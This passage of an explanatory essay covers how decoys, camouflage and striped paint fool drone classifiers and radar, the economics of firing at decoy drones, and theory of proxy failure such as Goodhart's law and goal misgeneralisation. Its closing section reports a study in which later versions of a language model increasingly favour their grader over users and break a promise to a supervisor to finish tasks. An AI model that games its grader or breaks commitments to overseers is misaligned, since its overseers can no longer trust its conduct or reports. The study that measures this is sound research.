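| Plain vehicles only | 86.6% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 75.4% |
| Plus black bars | 87.5% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| Plus generated camouflage | 87.7% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% |
| Plus generated camouflage, after adapting the generator | 86.1% | 68.9% | 74.3% | 76.5% |

Stripes are most like the multi-spectral covering, since they change the surface but not the shape. That covering lowered the detector's performance by about 11 points, far less than foliage or netting did. If stripes have a similar effect, they would make trucks harder to recognise but not hide them completely.

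The test used close-up photographs taken from ground level, in which the vehicles were generally easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. A drone that mistakes one kind of army truck for another has still found a truck, so the scores may overstate the protection. But a truck is smaller and less distinct in a drone's view, and the same paint might have a larger effect there.

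Several people doubt that the paint works, for reasons unrelated to training data. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. This is a good objection in general, but it may not apply to most Hornets, since Shumlianskyi describes two daylight cameras and only experimental use of a thermal one.

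Another objection is that the stripes are conspicuous. Newdick suggests that developers could train a drone to hunt for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar and any striped truck would be Russian. Van Etten similarly trained a detector to find computed patches. Newdick also thinks the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. If Brave1 is right that a person authorises every strike, there are few such places.

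But targeting the stripes would replace one proxy feature with another. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads where the Hornets look for targets. Suppose 20 striped army trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles use a road, and 1% of the civilian vehicles have bold black-and-white markings. A detector that mistook all such markings for the army's stripes would flag 20 army trucks and 20 civilian vehicles. Russian troops could also paint stripes on wrecks to use them as decoys.

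### Claims from the front

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the stripes in remarks on Ukrainian army television on 3 June. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he was speaking only days after the first photographs appeared. He also had good reason to tell Russian crews that their paint was useless. If his pilots choose targets by eye, he could be right about the strikes even if the software recognised none of the striped trucks.

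One of the Russian bloggers whom France 24 quoted thought that breaking up a truck's outline was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but added that this could only be tested in combat. The blogger had less reason than Kolesnyk to belittle the paint, but had no more data to support the view. Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian opposition site, relays a claim, also without figures, that even the Hornet's "more primitive" machine vision has no trouble with the stripes.

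No published results compare striped trucks with plain ones. Video of a burning striped truck would not be enough, because it would not show how many striped trucks got through or whether the software or the operator found that one. For the same reason, the number of ships hit is not enough to judge the noisemakers of 1943. A fair comparison would count how often the software pointed out striped and plain trucks on the same roads in similar light. Ukraine probably has enough footage from thousands of Hornet flights to do this, but it has an obvious reason to keep the answer secret.

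### Repainting and retraining

Even those who expect the paint to work think its effect will be short-lived. Humphreys said developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. The swirls appeared within days of the first stripes, though nobody has shown that they were a response to retraining.

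How much the paint helps depends on which side adapts faster. If Russia introduced a new pattern every 30 days and Ukraine needed 10 days to retrain, each pattern would work a third of the time. Moore said in her talk that if retraining takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The moderator cited a colleague's view that models have to change every week because Russian tactics do. He contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose developers can count on stop signs staying red.

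Stein and colleagues' results suggest that developers could retrain a detector without first collecting photographs of thousands of painted trucks. Their detector recovered much of the performance it had lost to foliage and netting without training on any photograph of a real camouflaged vehicle. Developers could similarly add stripes to photographs they already have, perhaps before Russia has painted a new pattern on any vehicle. But the quality of the imitation mattered. Training on generated multi-spectral camouflage made the detector slightly worse at recognising real examples, until the researchers used 14 real examples to adapt the generator. Newdick cautions that it is unclear how well retraining would cope with an endless supply of new patterns.

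Moore wanted to shorten the cycle by letting soldiers retrain models themselves. From about 100 applicants, Central Command had chosen five companies whose software needed little or no programming. Five groups of users were to try it the following month without help from the companies' engineers. "Maybe we're wrong," she said of the idea. Brave1 told RFE/RL that the Ukrainian side adapts continuously to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics, so outsiders cannot tell how many days a new coat of paint stays effective.

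## Decoy drones and dummy weapons in Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has mixed thousands of cheap decoy drones into its attacks on Ukrainian cities and power stations. Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russian factories build as the Geran. The two common decoys are the Gerbera, made of foam and plywood, and the wooden Parodiya. Both look much like a Shahed on radar.

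### A small drone with a large echo

The strength of a radar echo is proportional to σ/*R*⁴, where *R* is the distance to the object and σ is its *radar cross-section*, a measure of how strongly it reflects radio waves back to the radar. The delay of the echo gives *R*, so the radar's software can work out σ. Radio waves mostly pass through foam and wood, so a bare decoy's cross-section would be too small to pass for a Shahed's. If it were a hundredth of a Shahed's, the radar would also have to be about three times closer to detect the decoy.

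Both decoys therefore carry a *Luneburg lens*, a ball that slows radio waves most at its centre and gradually less towards its surface. This bends waves arriving from one direction so that they meet at a point on the far side. A reflective surface there sends them back through the lens, which straightens them into a beam aimed at the radar. The lens returns a strong echo over a wide range of directions, whereas a flat metal plate would do so only when it faced the radar squarely. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that the lens gives the Parodiya a radar signature similar to the larger Geran's.

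The decoys also move like attack drones, whereas chaff drifts slowly enough for radar to filter it out. Balloons drift too, and the radar reflectors that Russia hung from them in early 2023 apparently had little success, according to *Ukraine Decoy UAV*. The Gerbera, by contrast, flies along similar routes to an attack drone and has similar electronic and radar signatures, Jacob Parakilas of the research organisation RAND Europe told The Kyiv Independent.

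### How many of the drones are decoys

Rough early estimates put decoys at about half of the drones Russia launched. Glavnoe's *Even Russian decoy drones contain Western electronics* (2024) gives this share for the more than 2,000 drones launched in October 2024. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's head of communications, gave the same share in February 2025, according to Romanenko's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025). The proportion of decoys was higher on the night of 9 July 2025, when Russia launched 728 drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (2025). Censor.NET's *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025) reports Ihnat's statement that only a little over 300 were armed, which is about 41% of the total.

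In September 2025 Ukrainian officials began publishing the approximate number of armed drones in each attack. The 2025 figures below come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The figures for February and April 2026 come from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026).

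| Month | Drones launched | Armed attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 58% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 58% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 62% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 60% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 63% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 66% |

Decoys thus fell from about half of launches to about a third. Some writers still use the older figure. Maurin, the decoy manufacturer, says media reports put decoys at 50%, but the linked Ukrinform article, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, gives 40%.

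Monthly averages hide large differences between attacks in the share of drones that are armed. On the night of 5 December 2025, about 300 of 653 drones (46%) were armed. In small, targeted attacks the share can reach 80%. Russia therefore sends proportionally more decoys in large attacks, when the defenders are already busiest.

Decoys also make the defence look more successful than it is. Anokhin counts 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, so the defenders stopped about 83% of all drones. If every hit came from an armed drone, they stopped only 71% of the 3,065 armed drones.

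More recent official figures do not show the share of decoys. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives a single total of 4,455 for propeller-driven Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas, and lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds separately. On 2 December, 52 of the 77 drones in an overnight attack were jet-powered (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

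The Geran-4, one of the newer jet models, flies roughly three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2 (Welsch 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*). A Gerbera could not fly that fast, so a very fast drone is probably armed. But if Russia puts more of its warheads on jets and keeps building Gerberas, a slow drone will more often be a decoy.

A crew that recognises a Gerbera can no longer safely ignore it, because some now carry warheads and others gather information. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, October 2026) describes photographs of a larger version, the Gerbera-2, with a 10-kilogram warhead and a bag of incendiary mixture. Ukrainian military intelligence reports a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres, according to *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026). The original could fly up to 600 kilometres.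 Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) describes a Gerbera with two cameras for locating interceptor drones and air defences.

### Whether to fire at a possible decoy

Suppose a drone is armed with probability *p*, an armed drone would cause damage worth *D*, and an interceptor costs *c* and always hits. Holding fire costs *pD* on average, while firing costs *c*. Firing therefore pays when *pD* is greater than *c*, or

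*D* > *c*/*p*

According to Maurin, a Western anti-aircraft missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, while the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs $2,500. The table shows how much damage an armed drone would have to threaten for firing to be worth the money.

| Chance that the drone is armed | $1 million missile | $2,500 interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $2,500 |
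| 66% | $1.5 million | $3,800 |
| 50% | $2 million | $5,000 |
| 25% | $4 million | $10,000 |

In a hypothetical attack, 100 drones, half of them armed, head for sites where each armed drone would do $3 million of damage. Firing a $1 million missile at every drone costs $100 million and prevents $150 million of damage. This is the right choice even though the crews know half the missiles will hit decoys. The 50 missiles fired at decoys cost Ukraine $50 million, while the decoys cost Russia less than $500,000 at Maurin's figure of under $10,000 each.

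A decoy therefore only has to seem likely enough to be armed that firing at it is worthwhile. In this example, if Russia sent so many decoys that fewer than one drone in three was armed, holding fire would become cheaper than firing, but the armed drones would get through.

Stopping the same 100 drones with cheap Sting interceptors would cost only $250,000, including $125,000 spent on decoys. Russia would spend more on the decoys than Ukraine spent shooting them down, unless each decoy cost $2,500 or less. Identifying decoys would also save less money. When firing at every drone is worthwhile, perfect identification saves (1 − *p*)*c* per drone. At *p* = 0.5, that is $500,000 with the missile but only $1,250 with the Sting.

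Interceptors sometimes miss. If one hits with probability *h*, the threshold rises to *c*/(*ph*), so a Sting that hit half the time would need to prevent $10,000 of damage rather than $5,000.

When missiles are scarce, as Welsch reports they were in July 2026, a missile's price can also understate the cost of firing it. If the missile could otherwise have prevented $10 million of damage from a ballistic missile, firing it at a drone costs $10 million, and the threshold at *p* = 0.5 is $20 million. The formula also leaves out deaths, and a commander may fire at almost any *p* if there are homes beneath the drone's path. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Ukraine increasingly used electronic warfare to make the drones less accurate, because there were too many to shoot down. Jamming one more drone costs little, so it matters less whether that drone is a decoy.

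### Mock missiles on real drones

Russia can also influence the defenders' choice by making a drone look more dangerous than it is. In late 2025 observers first spotted a Shahed carrying a real R-60, an air-to-air missile that could threaten aircraft hunting it. Russia has since begun fitting mock R-60s to the drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*.

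Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the mock-up missiles were meant to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and attract interceptor units. Ukraine has many of these units across different services, and he expected all of them to go after a target that looked important, which would leave them less time for the rest of the attack. The missile is fake, but the Shahed underneath may still carry a warhead.

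A few real R-60s are enough to make the mock-ups credible, because a pilot has to consider that any missile might be real. Beskrestnov called for ways to tell real missiles from mock-ups but did not say how often the mock-ups had changed pilots' behaviour.

### Dummy weapons on the ground

On the ground, the attacker is usually the one who has to decide whether a target is real. The same inequality applies if *D* is now the value of destroying a real weapon. A drone that costs a small fraction of the price of a howitzer may be worth using on a target that is only possibly a howitzer.

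Ukrainian volunteers build copies of the American M777 howitzer from plywood. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that one group's model costs $500 to $600. It also reports that another group has supplied about 160 copies, each of which two people can assemble in three minutes without tools. Russian forces often attack the copies with Lancet drones. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* reports that inflatable decoys from the company Inflatech sell for far more, up to $100,000 each.

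Russia uses dummies too, including imitation T-72 tanks in Ukraine and inflatable jets at airfields in the north, as Litnarovych reports in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*. Some of its dummies are conspicuous on purpose. In December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher, found at a Russian position. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* explains that after Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area for the weapon. They find the exposed dummy first and may stop looking, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better camouflage.

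The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a similar case in which Russian troops disguised a damaged tank to look like the one that had just fired. The working tank was in a separate shelter nearby. The Ukrainians saw through the deception in both cases, so these examples don't show how often the method works.

People often cite inflated claims of destroyed weapons as evidence that decoys work. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* notes that by mid-2022 Russia claimed to have destroyed 44 HIMARS rocket launchers, when Ukraine had received only 16, and considers decoys the likely reason. Most of the claims were false, but Russian crews or officials could also have exaggerated, counted misses as hits or reported one launcher twice. American truck counts in Laos had several of the same problems, and in both cases nobody knows how much decoys added to the count.

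### Telling a real position from a dummy

A dummy launcher may have the right shape but lack the signs of use that a real one leaves around it. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes how one drone unit looks for Ukrainian positions. Soldiers at a real position launch drones, wear footpaths into the ground and run generators that give off heat. At night, a tablet screen may glint in the operator's optics. The unit attacks when several of these signs appear in the same place.

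It leaves suspected decoys for later and uses them as practice targets. New recruits fly captured drones to look for soldiers. If they find none before the battery runs low, they crash the drone into a dummy. A video of a drone hitting a decoy therefore does not prove that the decoy fooled the operator.

An invented example shows why checking for several signs is better than checking for one. Suppose half of the launchers an operator finds are dummies. Tracks, heat and recent movement each appear at 90% of the real launchers and 30% of the dummies, independently of one another. Checking for one sign and finding it raises the chance that a launcher is real from 50% to 75%. Finding all three raises it to 96%. But an operator who attacks only when all three are present will skip 27% of the real launchers. And if the dummies' crews learn to supply all three signs as often as real crews do, the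 signs will no longer help the operator distinguish real launchers from dummies.

Decoy builders have been adding the signs that real weapons give off. Early Ukrainian copies of HIMARS were wooden frames on pick-up trucks, while later ones are metal and emit heat and radar signals, according to the NZ Herald. The Snake Island Institute describes dummy guns with heated barrels, dummies that move on robotic platforms and smoke that imitates firing. Missing vehicle tracks remain a weakness, and *The Strategic Role Of Decoys* recommends putting decoys where real equipment has recently stood. It also helps to move decoys frequently, because real launchers rarely stay in one place.

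Sources disagree on how hard decoys are to recognise. Business Insider reports that drone operators can tell a fake tank from a real one fairly easily. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air-defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that Ukraine's decoys look real from reconnaissance drones at altitude. Both could be right, because electronic warfare and air defences have pushed the two armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, and an inflatable tank that is obviously fake up close may look real on such video.

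### Many adequate decoys or a few perfect ones

Alexander and Burlison argue that the US Army should follow Ukraine's example and use many medium-quality decoys. They focus on the Patriot, an expensive air-defence system whose radars and launchers Russia hunts. Ukrainian units build decoy Patriots from painted wood, metal and broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the parts around, and after a strike it tends to the wreckage as if a real Patriot had been hit. Crews rarely switch on the radars of real Patriots, so a decoy that emits no radar signal does not look suspicious.

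A decoy only has to look real until the enemy fires. Analysts who study the video afterwards may notice that the missiles are wooden, but by then the real unit has had time to fight or move. So it is wasted effort to add details that only those analysts would notice.

Cost strengthens the argument. In another invented example, one $100,000 decoy has a 90% chance of attracting an attack. The same money would buy about 180 plywood guns at $550 each, and if only one in five attracted an attack, the enemy would waste 36 shots on them. But a crew cannot put 180 guns in a field that would normally hold six, and soldiers have to carry, place and tend each one. Because the copies share a design, once the enemy learns to recognise one, the rest may stop working too.

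*The Strategic Role Of Decoys* cites a newspaper for the claim that three decoys for every real weapon increase the enemy's use of munitions by 70% and halve the damage, but it does not explain how these figures were measured. A simple model gives a similar result. If the enemy fires 1.7 times as many shots at random among four identical-looking targets, the real one receives 1.7/4, or about 43%, of the shots it would have received alone.

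Alexander and Burlison acknowledge that some conflicts will require very realistic decoys. But they complain that American Patriot batteries have no decoys at all, not even crude ones, and that a battery commander who wanted to use one would need approval from a division or corps.

In *Train to Lie*, Shaw (2026), a US Army officer, describes an exercise in Alaska in which the unit Shaw commanded put radios and heated tents in empty areas and made false snowmobile trails around them. The opposing force detected the radio signals and sent a drone to check, and its operator found heat and trails. This occasionally led the opposing force to launch attack drones at an empty tent. The decoys were cheap and simple, but they produced the signs that the opposing force checked for at each step. Shaw gives no success rate and says the US Army has no formal process for measuring whether such tricks work.

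### The evidence on automated classifiers

The decoy drones clearly imitate a feature that machines measure, the size of a radar echo. Ukrainian intelligence has recovered the lenses that enlarge the echo, and the physics behind them is well understood. However, nobody has published how many interceptors Ukraine has fired at decoys, and people usually take part in the decision to fire.

The evidence that dummies deceive image-recognition software is much weaker. Business Insider's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024) reports that Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thought the paintings were probably meant to attract Ukrainian drones that recognise aircraft by shape. His judgment concerns Russia's purpose and does not show that any drone attacked a painting.

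Maurin has not observed how decoys affect automated classifiers, but he hypothesises that a decoy either creates a false picture or at least uses up analysts' attention and computing capacity before the system rejects it. He did witness a deception that worked on people, near Pokrovsk in January 2025. He radioed for help from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that his side might already have lost, and two Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check the trench. Maurin also warns that a classifier trained on confirmed decoys will recognise their signature, so a design may work only until the enemy has examined a few.

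In September 2025, the Snake Island Institute listed AI recognition models among the tools for exposing decoys, but wrote that full automation "remains out of reach" and that human judgment was still decisive. It gave no error rates, and recognition software has improved since.

Some automation only tracks a target that an operator has chosen. According to Welsch, a Geran-4 can keep tracking its target if it loses contact with its operator during the final approach. If the operator has mistaken a dummy launcher for a real one, software that only tracks will steer the drone into the dummy, however well it tracks.

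## What the deceived systems were actually tracking

A torpedo that chased a noisemaker and a network that identified a tank by the grass around it both responded to something other than their targets, but for different reasons. Engineers designed the torpedo to follow noise, while the network learned to use the grass without anyone intending it. When the decoy was a mannequin dressed as a sentry, the image may not have held enough information for any rule to distinguish it from a real sentry.

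These examples show three gaps between a target class and the feature a system responds to:

- A *design gap* arises when the people who specify a system choose a feature that things outside the target class can share.
- A *learning gap* arises when several rules fit the training data and training produces one that the designers did not intend.
- An *observation gap* arises when a target and a non-target can produce the same sensor reading, so that no rule can separate them.

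The seismic sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail had both a design gap and an observation gap.

### Goodhart's law

A design gap may do little harm until someone exploits it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Picking the highest scores favors cases that scored too high by chance (*regressional*). Extreme scores may occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds (*extremal*). The person using the measure may intervene in a way that breaks its link to the goal (*causal*), or someone with different goals may break that link (*adversarial*).

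Their model of the adversarial variant fits military deception closely. Suppose an attacker wants to hit ships but can measure only a score, *G* + *X*. *G* is 1 for a ship and 0 for a decoy, and *X* is 1 for a loud object and −1 for a quiet one. The defender is happy to lose decoys, so it scores the same objects by *D* × *X*, where *D* is 1 for a decoy and −1 for a ship.

| Object | Attacker's score, *G* + *X* | Defender's score, *D* × *X* |
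|---|---|---|
| Loud ship | 2 | −1 |
| Loud decoy | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet ship | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet decoy | −1 | −1 |

If all four objects are at sea, an attacker who picks the one with the highest score hits a ship. But a defender who knows the attacker's formula will send out only the objects with a positive score in the last column, which are loud decoys and quiet ships. The object with the attacker's highest score is then a decoy, although the formula has not changed.

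El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from pursuing a measure in place of a goal depends on how often the two differ by a very large amount. If large differences are common enough, pursuing the measure too hard harms the goal instead of just failing to help it. Their result is about probability distributions and doesn't involve an opponent, but a deceiver can create large differences on purpose, as the Allies did with noisemakers far louder than their ships.

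### When several rules fit the data

A learning gap can appear without an opponent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back test data. They trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

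A network's ordinary test score did not reliably predict how it would do on the pixelated copies, so developers who chose the network with the best score would have left its behaviour on such images largely to chance.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with *structural* failures, in which an unwanted feature improves the test score, so training favours it every time. Their examples include a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous.

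The MSTAR radar benchmark looks closer to a case of underspecification. Shaya's networks did almost as well with most of the ground hidden as they did on full images, so developers had little reason from the test to prefer a rule that ignored the ground over one that used it.

Researchers have found a similar problem in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

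This is *goal misgeneralisation*: in new conditions, a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such failures can occur when developers train for the best average reward, even if they come close to achieving it.

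*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that comes closer to deception. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its penalties. The new bot worked as a decoy because it displayed the feature that had accompanied the right route in training.

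When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues do not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had lost its competence as well.

They also distinguish the objective designers intend, the one they build into the system, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. A design gap separates the first two, and a learning gap separates the last two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both gaps can occur in the same system. The scheme does not include an observation gap, which limits what even a perfect specification and perfect training can achieve.

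### What no image fully shows

The law of war gives the clearest example of an observation gap. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use" and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

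A camera can often show an object's nature, because a tank or a warship looks military wherever it is, but it may not show the object's use or purpose. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. The bus may look the same throughout. The ICRC points out elsewhere that a technology company's infrastructure can also become a military objective if a warring party uses it. A picture of a data centre does not show whose data the centre is processing.

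Suppose 100 buses look identical from outside and 20 of them are carrying soldiers. A detector that receives only pictures of the outside cannot tell them apart. It makes 80 errors if it labels them all as targets and 20 if it labels none. More generally, if a share *p* of the objects that produce a given reading are targets, no rule based on that reading alone can have an expected error rate on them below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Better training cannot lower that limit, but other information might, such as a report from someone who watched the soldiers board.

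Even a plainly military object can fail to meet the condition about military advantage. Destroying a tank that no longer works may bring no advantage, though the wreck may still look like a tank from the air.

The ICRC argues that recognizing an object's purpose or use depends on cues too subtle and context-dependent for a general target profile. It wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but negotiators had dropped this restriction from their draft by August 2026. The restriction would reduce the observation gap without closing it, because a plywood howitzer also looks military by nature. The separate rules that protect people are harder to apply, because the signs that someone is surrendering, injured or taking part in the fighting are highly contextual and can change quickly, according to the ICRC.

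### Telling the gaps apart

When an engineer wrote the rule, anyone who can read it can look for a design gap by listing what else would satisfy it. A trained network has no such rule to read, but four experiments can help to locate the fault:

1. Remove the target from the images and train a network on what is left. If it still identifies the target, the surroundings offer a shortcut.
2. Remove or replace the background in images given to the original network. If its answers change, it was probably using the background, unless the altered images were simply unfamiliar.
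3. Retrain the network with decoys labelled as non-targets. If it then rejects decoys it has never seen and still accepts real targets, the sensor data held enough information and the earlier rule was at fault.
4. Show a person the same data for the same length of time. If the person can pick out the target, the data were again sufficient.

If both the retrained network and the person fail, an observation gap is likely, though a larger network or one retrained on more varied decoys might have succeeded. The person's failure alone is weak evidence, since a network may detect differences that people cannot see.

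A trained network can also have a design gap. If someone labels every truck in the training images "enemy", a network that learns the labels perfectly will classify civilian trucks as enemy. Retraining with corrected labels would help only if something in the images distinguished civilian trucks from enemy ones.

Nobody is known to have run all four experiments on a fielded weapon, so some of the assignments below are judgments from incomplete evidence.

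| Case | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T5 torpedoes and noisemakers | Design | Other things can make a noise like a propeller's |
| Early radar and chaff | Design | Metal strips can return an echo as strong as a bomber's |
| Radar trackers and repeater jammers | Design | The tracker followed the stronger signal |
| Heat-seeking missiles and flares | Design | The seeker followed any small, hot source |
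| The AIM-9P and Soviet flares | Design | Engineers apparently worked from American flares alone |
| Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail | Design and observation | Animals shook the ground too, and vibration did not show who owned a truck |
| Counts of destroyed trucks | Design | A wreck with fuel inside also burned |
| Somersaulting Marines | Probably learning | The training data showed people walking |
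| Marines under a box | Learning, perhaps observation | Video would show the box moving, but a still image might show only a box |
| Radar images of vehicles | Learning | The vehicle and the ground indicated the same label |
| Computed camouflage | Learning | A person can still see the vehicle or the wearer |
| Tyres on bombers | Unclear | No public test shows whether they work, or on what kind of software |
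| Striped trucks | Learning, if the paint works | A person can still see the truck |
| Decoy drones | Design and observation | A lens enlarges the echo, and the echo does not show whether a drone is armed |
| Mannequins and dummy weapons | Often observation | A brief or blurred image may look the same as one of the real thing |

The older cases are mostly design gaps because engineers wrote the rules. Learning gaps appear only with trained networks, but observation gaps have existed as long as the sensors have.

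### A wrong objective, or only errors?

A trained classifier that an opponent has deceived may have learned the wrong objective, or it may have learned the right one imperfectly and made errors on difficult inputs.

The definition used by Shah and colleagues lets us say that a system has a wrong objective even if it contains no representation of a goal or desire to pursue one. It covers any learning system whose behaviour is competent and consistent with some unintended goal. The distinction also matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improvements which normally help a system in new conditions may be useless or harmful if it is pursuing the wrong goal. If a network relies on the ground, for instance, a sharper radar image might make it better at recognising the ground.

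However, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of skill and failures of goal are hard to separate in a system that learns from labelled examples. Their game-playing agent took a long series of actions, and its success in getting past obstacles showed that it was still competent when it missed the coin. A classifier gives only one answer per image, which provides less evidence of competence. One can also redescribe any set of mistakes as success at something else. Calling a detector that misses people lying down "a perfect detector of upright people" may only restate its errors.

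Even the game-playing agent did not have one clear objective, because the part that chose its actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent kept running through it each of the 114 times it got there. Yet its estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall.

One way to settle what a system was tracking is to compare how well each description predicts its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation this way, comparing how probable the agent's actions would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable they would be if it were pursuing none.

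The same comparison works for a classifier. Suppose a detector accepts all 10 people who are standing up and misses all 10 who are lying down. If it were guessing, the chance of this result would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If it accepted upright shapes and made a mistake 5% of the time, the chance would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. However, a detector that had learned to recognise people but often missed them in unusual poses could produce the same result. A coat on an upright stand would help separate the two explanations, because only the detector of upright shapes should accept it.

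A successful decoy is better evidence of a wrong objective than successful camouflage, because a decoy gets the system to accept something for having a particular feature. Camouflage may only break the recognition process, as turning the view upside down did to Shah and colleagues' agent. Most of the public evidence on trained networks concerns camouflage or missed targets, including the Marines and the computed patterns. Whether the patterns exploit errors at all is in dispute, since non-robust features may actually help predict the class.

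The radar experiments provide some evidence of a wrong objective, since Shaya's network did better in unfamiliar scenes when the ground was hidden. But even then it did far worse than in familiar scenes, and much of that remaining failure may be ordinary error.

### Models that follow their grader

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming. An automated grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what users and developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that has learned to satisfy the grader will act the same as one that has learned to do what the developers intended.

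To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues taught models that the grader and other parties wanted different things (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. For each comparison, they generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one collection, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and in a second collection these preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each collection and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

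The documents described only what each party preferred, so the copies could not simply imitate a model in the text. The researchers then calculated

*R*(grader wants *A*, users want *B*) − *R*(grader wants *B*, users want *A*)

where *R* is the share of answers written in style *A*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties had to disagree, because in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

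Later versions favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law more than earlier versions did, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. How much they favored any one of those three over another changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

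| Version of the model | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

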